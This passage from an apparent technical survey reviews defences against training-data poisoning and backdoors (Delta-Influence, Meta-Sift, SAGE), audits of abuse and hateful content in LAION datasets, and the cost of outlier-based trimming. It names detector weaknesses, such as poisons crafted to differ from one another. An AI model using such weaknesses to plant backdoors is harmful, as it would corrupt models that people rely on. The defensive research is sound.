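Outlier tests use only the files in the collection, but a defender may have other information. The owner of a model already in use may notice a picture that it gets wrong. An expert may have checked a few training images and confirmed which are poisoned. Someone who knows how an attack works can make poisoned images and train a classifier to recognize them.

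### Tracing one misclassified image

Suppose a deployed model classifies a photograph of a dog with a yellow square as "cat". If v in the influence formula is the gradient of the loss on this photograph, with "cat" as its label, the training images that contributed most to that answer should score highest, which should put the planted images at the top of the list.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) tested influence functions in *Poison Forensics* against a standard patch backdoor on CIFAR-10. Precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs. The researchers attributed the poor accuracy to poisons working as a group, which makes each one's effect small and hard to measure.

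Their alternative looks for groups of training examples that cause the misclassification. It clusters the examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses a fast unlearning procedure to find and discard clusters that the misclassification doesn't depend on. Repeating this leaves a small set of suspected poisons. Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, more than 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

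Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found another cause in the formula. The score grows with the length of the training image's gradient, and that gradient is short for a poison the model has learned well. For example, if we leave out the Hessian and the test gradient has length 1, a poisoned image whose gradient has length 0.01 and points almost the same way as the test gradient (a cosine of 0.9) scores 0.009. A difficult cat photograph with length 0.2 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 0.02 and ranks higher. Dividing each gradient by its length changes the scores to 0.9 for the poison and 0.1 for the cat, so the poison ranks higher.

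They tested this by hiding 150 images of handwritten zeros among 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, then looking for the training images that mattered most for recognizing a zero. The usual estimators consistently failed to rank the zeros as influential. The correction increased the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times. In tests on images, text and speech, their best version often found every poisoned example without flagging a clean one. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that both this method and Shan's do worse when the training data is unbalanced, as web collections usually are.

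### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, report that newer influence methods still often fail to trace an error to its poisons. They name TRAK and EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easier to invert. Their own method compares two sets of influence scores:

1. Compute the influence of every training image on the model's wrong answer for the test image.
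2. Transform the test image in ways that break its link to the poisoned images but hardly change its relation to clean ones.
3. Compute the influence scores again.
4. Flag the training images whose scores have dropped sharply, which the paper calls influence collapse.
5. Remove the flagged images and retrain, or use another unlearning method.

For example, a planted dog with the yellow square might have a score of 6 for the original photograph and 1 after a transformation that destroys the square. A real cat that looks like the dog might go from 8 to 7. The cat has the higher original score, but the planted dog's score drops by 5 and the cat's by only 1. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, though the transformation has to damage it. Blurring would erase a small square but might leave a hat recognizable.

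Li and colleagues tested the method against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In every setting, removing the examples it flagged undid the attack better than removing those flagged by any of five other detection methods.

The first version of *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports a CIFAR-100 test with 125 poisoned images among 50,000. The method found all of them, but only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned. It therefore flagged about 4,300 images, or 8.6% of the training set, and about 4,200 of those were good. A random selection of that size would contain about 11 of the poisoned images, so the scores carry a lot of information, but a defender who deleted every flagged image would also lose the 4,200 good ones.

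Delta-Influence has to start from a test image. Tracing from a known poisoned training image failed on CIFAR-10, so a defender who finds one poison while inspecting the data can't use the method to find the others.

### Why reference sets are hard to build

Many other defences compare the training data with a small reference set of supposedly clean images. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added a few poisoned or mislabelled images to the reference sets of five such defences.

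| Defence and its measure | Bad images in the set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which looks for backdoored models: AUROC | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors: attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors: attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
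| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels: accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The frequency detector looks for unusual patterns in an image's fine detail. One bad image in its reference set made it perform much worse than guessing, which would have caught 50%.

People can't reliably keep such sets clean either. Zeng and colleagues made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack, and hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies, with three judging each set. The inspectors missed 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, 11% when it changed both labels and pixels, and more than 86% when it changed only pixels. Flagging 10% of the images at random would have missed 90%. The inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images. The photographs were only 32 pixels wide, so inspectors might do better on larger ones.

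Outlier scores also didn't help when the team used them in reverse, to keep the most normal-looking images of each class. On CIFAR-10, choosing by self-influence let in more poisoned images than choosing at random for seven of twelve attacks, and choosing by a spectral score did so for three.

Meta-Sift splits the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. If poisoned images are unlike clean ones, a model trained on clean images should predict them badly, so the split should separate the two. In its developers' tests on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images it picked as clean included no poisoned ones for any of the twelve attacks. With a reference set chosen this way, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of the images poisoned with a patch, compared with 89.3% for a truly clean set and 44.9% for a random one. The method still assumes that poisoned images are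 unlike clean ones, and a poisoned picture of a cat in a hat with the correct label may not raise the loss much.

### SAGE and its 22 confirmed images

*SAGE* uses a smaller reference set that includes confirmed poisons. For CIFAR-10, the set has 20 confirmed clean images, two from each class, and two confirmed poisoned images. The poisoned images show which part of the embedding space the attack uses, while the clean ones show only what normal data looks like.

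No classifier could learn much from 22 images, so SAGE doesn't train on them. The team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to give images of the same class similar embeddings, and then froze it. Every remaining training image gets the score

ĝ = Σ exp(τ · sim_j) · g_j / Σ exp(τ · sim_j)

where the sums run over the confirmed images, sim_j is the cosine similarity between the image and confirmed image j, and g_j is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ, learned along with the network, controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

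For example, take τ = 13 and a dog photograph with a similarity of 0.5 to both confirmed poisons, 0.45 to the two confirmed clean dogs and 0.1 to the other 18 clean images. Its score is 0.64, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity were 0.45 to the poisons and 0.5 to the clean dogs, its score would be 0.33 and SAGE would keep it. Without any confirmed clean dogs, an ordinary dog with a similarity of 0.45 to the poisons and 0.1 to everything else would score 0.90. This is why the balance of classes among the confirmed clean images matters. In one comparison, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images when it had two confirmed clean images per class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the confirmed clean images were drawn at random.

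τ is uncertain because the paper reports about 13 in one test of the network and 3.5 in another that appears to use the same settings. With τ at 3.5, the first dog would score 0.25 and stay in the training data.

The main tests on CIFAR-10 covered three attacks without a trigger, each at three strengths, with 500 poisoned images. SAGE found between 480 and 500 of them on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, which is 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. These are the results for Gradient Matching with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, averaged over 20 trials:

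| Defence | Poisoned images removed | All images removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift in reverse | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC, which removes images with isolated gradients, discarded 40% of the data but caught far fewer poisoned images than the roughly 200 that a random 40% would have included. Meta-Sift is designed to pick out clean images, but the test used it to find poisoned ones by discarding the 1,000 images it rated lowest.

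The last two columns are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed 225 of 50,000 images, too few to explain a loss of almost five percentage points in accuracy, so the undefended models were probably trained differently from the defended ones. If so, this difference may also explain some of the fall in attack success, especially for Deep k-NN, which left 461 poisoned images in the data. The numbers of poisoned images found are better evidence for SAGE than the attack success rates.

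The comparison is cleaner for the Bullseye Polytope attack at the same strength, where the researchers retrained a pretrained network and accuracy hardly changed. SAGE removed 832 images, of which 496 were poisoned, while EPIC removed 9,237, of which 481 were poisoned. Both found nearly all the poisoned images, but EPIC discarded about eleven times as much data.

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. It removed 187 images, including 126 of the 250 poisoned ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10% (from six of 20 trials to two). EPIC removed about 40,000 images, including 87 of the poisoned ones, and the success rate stayed at 30%. At SAGE's default of two confirmed clean images per class, this dataset would need 400, compared with 20 for CIFAR-10.

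The team also tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 1% of the training set. Narcissus optimizes its trigger, while the three Wicked Oddities attacks use fixed triggers and choose which images to put them on. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on test images with the trigger.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
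|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 7% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 10% |
| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 7% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE, which both look for poisoned images that stand apart in the embeddings, stopped Narcissus but did little against most of the other attacks. FLARE, which combines unusual activations from all the network's layers, stopped all four attacks, but the resulting models were only 46% to 55% accurate. SAGE kept accuracy at 93% to 95%, but the backdoors still worked on 27% to 46% of images, which is a serious weakness.

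### Where the two confirmed poisons come from

The experimenters had planted the poisons, so they could take two from their own list, but a defender has to find them. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who makes no mistakes must examine about 200 random images to find two. Inspectors like those in the Meta-Sift study, who caught at most 14% of pixel-only poisons, would need to examine about 1,400, and they would also wrongly flag about 130 clean images. *SAGE* assumes a forensic examination instead of a quick look, but each image then takes longer to check. At the poisoning rate that Carlini and colleagues used against a CLIP-type model, 1,000 images in 400 million, even the perfect expert would have to examine about 800,000 images.

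### Training a detector on known attacks

Defenders can make their own poisoned images to use as confirmed examples, instead of searching for them. Gupta and Passerone took 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and made an altered copy of each. They computed embeddings with ImageBind, a pretrained network with 1.2 billion parameters, and trained four kinds of classifier to tell the originals from the copies. The best, a support vector machine, made no errors on the held-out images even when trained on only 100 of the 1,000 images.

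Those figures don't show that the method detects poison. The copies are adversarial examples, which projected gradient descent (PGD) changes step by step until an already trained model misclassifies them. The study didn't train a model on the altered images to see whether they changed what it learned. The changes were also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.1 is about 25 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 22 for the strongest Gradient Matching poisons in the SAGE tests.

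The detectors also worked well on new images. Gupta and Passerone tested them on 26,000 images from the same ten classes and on two collections of faces, which they altered with PGD and a different, much smaller network. The support vector machine was the best of the four detectors on all three datasets.

The detectors carried over less well to new attacks. They did well on images altered with FGSM, a single-step attack related to PGD, but worse on the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. Each test used only 100 images, all altered, so the tests don't measure false alarms. None included a backdoor trigger or a clean-label poison like those of Geiping and colleagues. Gupta and Passerone plan to add a detector for each further attack, but a defender can do this only for attacks that are already known.

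### When the defender's knowledge is wrong

| Method | What the defender must know | When the defender can use it | If that knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Influence | One test image that an attack made the model misclassify | After the attack has worked | The flagged images have nothing to do with an attack |
| SAGE | A few confirmed poisoned images, and clean ones from every class | Before training | Poisons stay in, or clean images go |
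| Supervised detector | Examples of the attack | Before training | Attacks of another kind can pass |

Most errors are not caused by an attack. A classifier with 95% accuracy misclassifies 500 of 10,000 clean test images. Shan and colleagues also point out that someone may have altered the test image to fool a model whose training data is sound. If a defender traces an ordinary error to training images and removes them, the removed images are good or, at best, accidentally bad. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore check first whether the test image is the target of an attack. An attacker who plants few images needs each to have a strong effect, so a target has an unusual number of highly influential training images, while other test images tend to have many weak influences and few strong ones.

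Confirming a poisoned image as clean is probably the worse mistake for SAGE. If one of the two "clean" dogs in the earlier example were really a poison with a similarity of 0.6 to the photograph, the photograph's score would fall from 0.64 to 0.32 and the photograph would stay in the data. The poisons most similar to the misjudged one would get the most protection. The team didn't test this error, or an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons different from one another so that two confirmed ones are little help in finding the rest.

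A supervised detector trained on an incomplete set of examples may label poisoned images from a new attack as clean with full confidence. The defender then has no misclassified picture or confirmed poison to show that the examples were incomplete.

Delta-Influence and SAGE have not been tested together, but each could supply what the other lacks. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, 0.25% of all training images were poisoned, compared with 2.9% of those that Delta-Influence flagged. An expert looking for two poisons would have to examine about 70 flagged images instead of 800 from the whole collection. SAGE could then use those two poisons to decide which of the remaining 4,200 or so good images to keep.

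## Can an anomaly detector find illegal, hateful or sexual images?

No published study seems to have run an Isolation Forest, or any other unsupervised detector, on a collection of images to find harmful content. The evidence is indirect, mostly from audits of web collections and tests on text. It suggests that an outlier score alone would do badly.

### Why rarity is a poor guide

Sexual images are too common on the web to be outliers. The nonprofit LAION removed 176 million links, or 3% of the total, from its LAION-5B collection in a cut meant to take out most of the sexual images (LAION, 2024). A random subsample of 256 images from the original collection would contain about eight of the removed images. Each would also have many close neighbours in the full collection, so masking would affect both an Isolation Forest and a nearest-neighbour detector.

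Child sexual abuse material is far rarer. Auditors confirmed 1,008 links to it in LAION-5B, about one in 5.8 million. But a rare image isn't necessarily an outlier. Most of these images scored very high on LAION's own classifier for unsafe images, which works on embeddings, so they probably lie among millions of legal pornographic pictures. They are also so rare that even a ranking with an AUROC of 0.999 would be of little use, because an average of 5.85 million other images would rank above each abuse image.

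Influence scores that measure the effect on accuracy, or on the loss on ordinary validation images, can miss harmful images too, since these can change what a model is able to produce without making it less accurate. The Stanford researchers who audited LAION-5B wrote that the abuse images probably influence an image generator's output, though not necessarily by much, since it can already combine sexual activity and children as concepts. They considered repeated copies especially harmful because these reinforce the images of specific victims, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

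### How auditors found abuse images in LAION-5B

The audit followed a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had noticed a caption that seemed to describe child abuse. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the collection for the Stanford Internet Observatory by combining several methods. He explained them in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

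1. Select the entries that LAION's classifier rated most likely to be unsafe.
2. Submit their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images. These are perceptual hashes, which still match after small changes to a picture.
3. Pass the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them, to weed out false ones.
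4. Use the embeddings to find the images most similar to the confirmed ones, and check those with PhotoDNA as well.
5. Run a classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn on images that PhotoDNA didn't recognize, and send the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
6. Compare the cryptographic hashes in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

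The researchers never viewed the abuse images themselves.

The fourth step searches around known matches, which is nearly the opposite of outlier detection. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of the data. A search around 27 matches produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognized 88 of these, or 4.5%, compared with one in 5.8 million. The 88 matches were 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. Such copies would also lower each other's anomaly scores in a nearest-neighbour detector.

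The audit found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008. The Stanford report calls this a "significant undercount" because the lists of known images are incomplete, the classifiers make mistakes, and about 30% of the links the team checked were dead. Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times as high.

LAION disagrees. It compared its files with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008, and considers this an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead. But the limit covers only material the organizations already knew about, and an exact hash misses a known image that someone has resized or saved again. LAION could run this check because it had computed hashes of its images in early 2023, in response to the poisoning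 study by Carlini and colleagues.

### Cleaning the collection

If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of abuse images. LAION therefore removed them together with tens of millions of other entries. One version of the cleaned dataset leaves out 65 million images (1.1%) that had very high unsafe scores and also triggered a keyword filter. The stricter version leaves out the 176 million.

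LAION set the score threshold for the first version at 0.95 and describes this as the lowest score among the identified abuse images. However, its clean-up log includes 92 images from Thiel that scored below 0.95. The threshold would have missed these images, but they were found using hash lists. LAION concludes that current filters alone aren't reliable enough and recommends that anyone compiling web data get hash lists from child-protection organizations.

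Cleaning the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. Thiel praised the cleaned version but called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of those models, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, remained easily accessible until Runway ML took it down around the time the dataset was re-released.

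### Hateful captions and ordinary pictures

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, looked for hate in the captions rather than the pictures. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and ran them through a text classifier trained to detect racism and misogyny. They counted a caption if the classifier gave it a probability above 50% of being hateful, targeted at a group or person, or aggressive.

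The rate of such captions was 0.298% in LAION-400M, or about 1.2 million captions, and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, or about 8 million. The second rate is 15% higher than the first. The team reports an increase of about 12% because it compares the top of the first rate's confidence interval with the bottom of the second's.

Size alone may not explain the higher rate. LAION required a closer match between picture and caption for the smaller collection, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that the scraper also drew more on low-quality parts of the web for the larger one. The text classifier's judgements are also debatable. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption that said President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants.

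The hate score for captions was only weakly correlated (0.23) with LAION's unsafe score for images. About 6% of the captions on images rated unsafe were hateful, compared with 0.24% of those on images rated safe. Because far more images were rated safe, these rates imply that about two thirds of the hateful captions accompany safe-rated images. Some captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied an inoffensive picture, so a detector that uses only image embeddings could not find these pairs.

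### What a classifier adds

LAION's classifier takes an image's CLIP embedding and returns a score between 0 and 1. It was right on 96.1% of 3,000 images labelled by hand, so the embeddings contain information about sexual content. An outlier detector can use the same embeddings, but it has no labels to show which differences between images matter.

Classifiers also make mistakes. The pipeline for *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual web corpus of text and images, used two nudity classifiers together. The team inspected 1,000 of the removed images and found that only 63.4% were sexual. They found no sexual images in a sample of 1,000 that the filter had kept, but the true rate among the kept images could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three million images in a collection of a billion.

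### The closest tests of outlier detectors

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TAD-Bench*, ran Isolation Forest and seven other detectors on text embeddings. They built the data from labelled collections so that about 3% of the texts were anomalies, and hid the labels from the detectors. The table shows the range of AUROC across six of the embedding models.

| Collection | Anomalies | Isolation Forest | k-nearest neighbour |
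|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Spam | 0.88–0.91 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.53–0.74 | 0.17–0.37 |
| Hate-speech dataset | Hate speech | 0.35–0.50 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Social media posts | Offensive language | 0.41–0.56 | 0.41–0.56 |

Isolation Forest found email spam easily because much of it consists of odd spellings and links. On hate speech it did no better than chance, and with most of the networks it ranked hateful texts as more normal than harmless ones. Cao and colleagues found that hateful and offensive texts are scattered among normal ones. Spam, however, forms compact clusters, which probably explains the nearest-neighbour detector's poor results on text messages.

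These results may not carry over to images, since a nude photograph is easier to recognize than a sarcastic insult. Hateful images are perhaps more like sarcastic insults, because the meaning of a symbol or caricature also depends on context.

Lee, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data*, tested detectors on hateful images, but they specified what to look for with 420 hateful phrases about Jews and Muslims. They used CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space, and trained ten points in that space to represent everything else. This training used only sentences such as "This is a photo of a {}", filled in with about 370,000 English words, and took less than two minutes on one GPU. An image counts as hateful if it lies closer to the phrases than to the ten points.

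The method separated 892 antisemitic and Islamophobic images from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.99. At a threshold that catches 95% of the hateful images, it would also flag 1.8% of the harmless ones, or 18 million in a billion. The harmless images were mostly plants, scenery and textures, so the test doesn't show whether the method can tell a hateful caricature from a news photograph of a mosque.

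Six other methods that use CLIP scored between 0.76 and 0.99. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to an assumption that classes have clear boundaries, which an abstract idea like hate lacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the older methods still reached 0.97. They left out methods that need example images, because collecting hateful images to train a detector raises ethical problems.

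A few harmful examples can also improve a detector that measures unusualness. In tests on text, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an AUROC of about 0.85 for the best detector of harmful requests that was given no examples of them. With ten examples, the AUROC rose to 0.94. Another approach is to train the detector only on harmful content, so that harmful content counts as normal and everything else as unusual. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) does this with hate speech and HBOS, the histogram-based detector.

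### Where outlier scores could still help

Hash lists contain only known images, and classifiers may miss kinds of content that were not in their training data. *UnsafeBench* (2024) notes that widely used image safety classifiers were trained on real-world images, but generators now produce unsafe images too. A curator could run an anomaly detector on the images that passed the other checks and have reviewers look at the highest-scoring ones. The reviewers might find a new hate symbol or an unfamiliar style of generated image before anyone has collected examples of it. This would work only while such images are scarce, because once many people post them, they form a group of their own and no longer stand out.

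Most images reviewers found this way would probably be harmless, like the placeholder pictures that Huang and colleagues found at the top of their ranking. But one confirmed harmful image can lead reviewers to many others, as the neighbour search in LAION-5B showed.

Outlier scores could also help decide what reviewers see first. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes classifiers that look for uncatalogued abuse images, which specialist reviewers then confirm. Google also offers its classifiers to others to help them prioritize material for review. Sorting by a classifier's score alone may show reviewers thousands of similar pictures. Picking images that are unusual among the flagged ones would instead show them more kinds of classifier mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit of either use.

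Either way, the hash check has to come before anyone opens a file. Viewing or possessing child abuse images is a federal crime in the US, even by accident, so a curator can't simply browse a list of suspicious pictures.

### Tracing unsafe outputs to training data

An influence score can measure how training examples affect things other than accuracy. It can trace an unsafe output to the examples that made it more likely, just as it can trace a misclassified photograph to poisoned images.

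*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with a method called DABUF. It reduces each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, then compares the direction of each training example's gradient with that of the unsafe target. Comparing only directions avoids the problem Hammoudeh and Lowd found, that poisons get low scores because their gradients are small.

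Long answers weakened the signal because most words in a harmful answer are harmless. For long answers, Pan and colleagues instead used confirmed unsafe training examples as the target. A moderation classifier picked fewer than 200 candidates from over 40,000 examples, and people checked them. The researchers then used gradients to search for the remaining unsafe examples.

In the main experiments, the team added 97 or 65 harmful exchanges to about 41,600 harmless ones, or roughly 0.2% of the data. The paper reports less than 0.025%, which doesn't match these counts. DABUF improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 7.5% over the best existing detectors, and by up to 44.1% in a separate test on gender bias. Models retrained without the flagged examples were also safer.

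The same calculation is possible for image generators, but these experiments covered only text. It would suit sexual or hateful pictures better than child abuse material, because it starts from unsafe outputs and confirmed examples, which would be illegal to hold if they showed child abuse.

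## How many good images are lost, and which ones?

An outlier score only ranks the images, so someone has to choose a cutoff for removal. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the Isolation Forest has a setting called contamination, the share of images that the curator expects to be bad. With contamination at 5%, the program flags the 5% of images with the highest scores, even if the collection contains no bad images. By default, it flags every image that scores above 0.5, the score for a typical path length. A trimming budget works like contamination and also has to be guessed.

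### Choosing the budget

Chhabra and colleagues tried five budgets on CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs labeled by crowd workers. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the Isolation Forest and for ranking by gradient length (L2 norm).

| Version and method | None removed | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate (9% wrong labels), Isolation Forest | 90.87 | 91.77 | 91.36 | 91.57 | 91.92 | 92.08 |
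| Aggregate, L2 norm | 90.87 | 92.10 | 92.21 | 92.70 | 92.63 | 92.78 |
| Random (17% wrong labels), Isolation Forest | 89.17 | 90.03 | 90.20 | 90.06 | 90.38 | 90.62 |
| Random, L2 norm | 89.17 | 90.72 | 90.25 | 90.63 | 90.50 | 91.21 |
| Worst (40% wrong labels), Isolation Forest | 82.27 | 83.74 | 83.72 | 84.22 | 84.44 | 83.25 |
| Worst, L2 norm | 82.27 | 84.48 | 82.99 | 84.09 | 84.35 | 84.43 |

Every budget improved on the untrimmed model, but it isn't clear from the table which one to choose. On Aggregate and Random, both methods did best at 12.5%, the largest budget tested, so the best value may be higher. On Worst, the Isolation Forest lost 1.2 points between 10% and 12.5%, although the data must still have contained thousands of mislabelled images. Chhabra and colleagues chose 5% for their main experiments because it gave consistently good results, yet the L2 norm had its lowest score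 on Worst at that budget. They call the choice of budget a fundamental limitation of outlier detection, with little consensus on how to solve it.

The Aggregate version has about 4,500 wrong labels, and a budget of 12.5% removes 6,250 images. At least 1,700 of the removed images therefore had correct labels, but accuracy still rose. CIFAR-10 can spare some images because it has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, but collections with many rare subjects have less to spare.

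### When bad images are rare

Suppose a million images contain 100 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. It flags 50,085 images, and only 90 of them (0.18%) are poisoned. The same detector looks much better when bad images are common:

| Bad images in a million | Bad images flagged | Good images flagged | Share of flagged images that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
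| 100 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |

In the collection with 100 poisoned images, half of the flagged images will be poisoned only if the detector flags just 90 clean images, which is 0.009% of the clean images instead of 5%.

Fewer good images are lost if people check the flagged images and delete only those they judge to be bad. At ten seconds an image, checking 50,085 images takes about 139 hours. Without a detector, reviewers would have to check 900,000 images on average to find 90 poisons, which would take 18 times as long. Reviewers can stop when they run out of time, so the order of the flagged images matters more than their number. The first 1,000 images contain about two of the 90 poisons if the poisons are spread evenly over the list, but may contain nearly all of them if they are concentrated at the top. This is why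 precision at k was the more useful measure for the off-topic skin photographs.

Reviewers also make mistakes. At the error rates of the inspectors in the Meta-Sift study, they would delete about 4,500 clean images and at most 13 of the 90 poisons, if the poisons differed from clean images only in their pixels. Deleting everything on the list would remove all 90 poisons but also 49,995 clean images. Review therefore works better for faults that people can see, such as wrong labels and off-topic pictures, than for clean-label poisons.

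### Rare images that a model needs

Losing 5% of the good images would hardly matter if they were a random sample. In an experiment on ImageNet, removing a random 32% of the training images lowered accuracy by only about 2.6 percentage points. But an anomaly detector flags images because they are unusual, and some unusual images are more useful for training than the average image.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran that experiment in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* to measure how much each training image has to be memorized. Their memorization score is the probability that a network labels an image correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If networks recognize the white peacock 95% of the time after training with it and 20% of the time after training without it, its score is 0.75. This is self-influence, measured by retraining instead of with gradients.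 To score every image at once, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each image compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't.

About 32% of the ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled pictures, so the useful ones must have contributed considerably more to accuracy than the average image.

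They then found 1,015 pairs of images in CIFAR-100 in which a memorized training image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. They removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test images.

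Some of this loss is an artefact, because the pairs with the strongest effects were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and in most of those pairs the images looked alike without coming from the same set. Trimming 5% of the data could easily remove all the training images involved.

A detector can't separate the useful images from the useless ones, because both behave alike in training. In Feldman's theory, which these experiments tested, rare useful examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and wrong labels. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in machine learning, makes the same point. Unlike the mislabelled wolf, the white peacock improves the prediction on some other image, but a curator can measure this only with a validation set that contains another white peacock.

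The choice of network layer also affects which good images may be lost. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times as fast, but it found only 38 images with a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The trained network had already placed the memorized images close to others in their class. An outlier test on embeddings from a network that has trained on the collection may therefore keep many rare images but also miss mislabelled ones.

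Rare images may help a model with more than near look-alikes. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

### Hard examples and the size of the collection

Data pruning, which shrinks a training set to save computation, usually does the opposite of outlier removal, discarding the easiest examples and keeping the hardest. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that, in a simple mathematical model of learning, it is better to keep the hard examples when data are plentiful and the easy ones when data are scarce. The paper reports the same switch for a ResNet-18 trained on pruned versions of CIFAR-10. Hard examples mislead a network that has too little data to learn the basics, but with a lot of data the network learns the easy examples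 without trouble and its remaining errors are on the outliers.

Sorscher and colleagues also developed a difficulty score that needs no labels. They grouped the image embeddings into clusters and measured how far each image lay from the nearest cluster centre. This is a kind of outlier score, but they used it to decide which images to keep.

However, their mathematical model leaves out the bad data that cleaning is meant to remove. All its labels are correct, so every hard example is valid. In a web collection, some hard images are mislabelled or off-topic, and keeping all the hard images would keep those too.

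Keeping the hard examples can also affect classes unequally. *DRoP* (2024) reports that leading pruning methods keep average accuracy high but greatly widen the accuracy gap between classes. It also cites a 2023 study in which mild pruning (keeping 80% to 90% of the data) improved accuracy on the classes that were hardest for the network.

More recent, much larger experiments support the point about plentiful data. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on 10 billion and on 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, with equal computation. The larger collection made no significant difference on common benchmarks such as ImageNet, which mostly show Western subjects. But it raised one model's accuracy at identifying which country a photograph of a household object came from, from 35.9%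 to 41.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this gain to rare cultural subjects, which appear often enough to learn only in a very large collection. A curator who removed unusual images might lose this benefit without seeing any change on ImageNet.

### Which groups lose the most images

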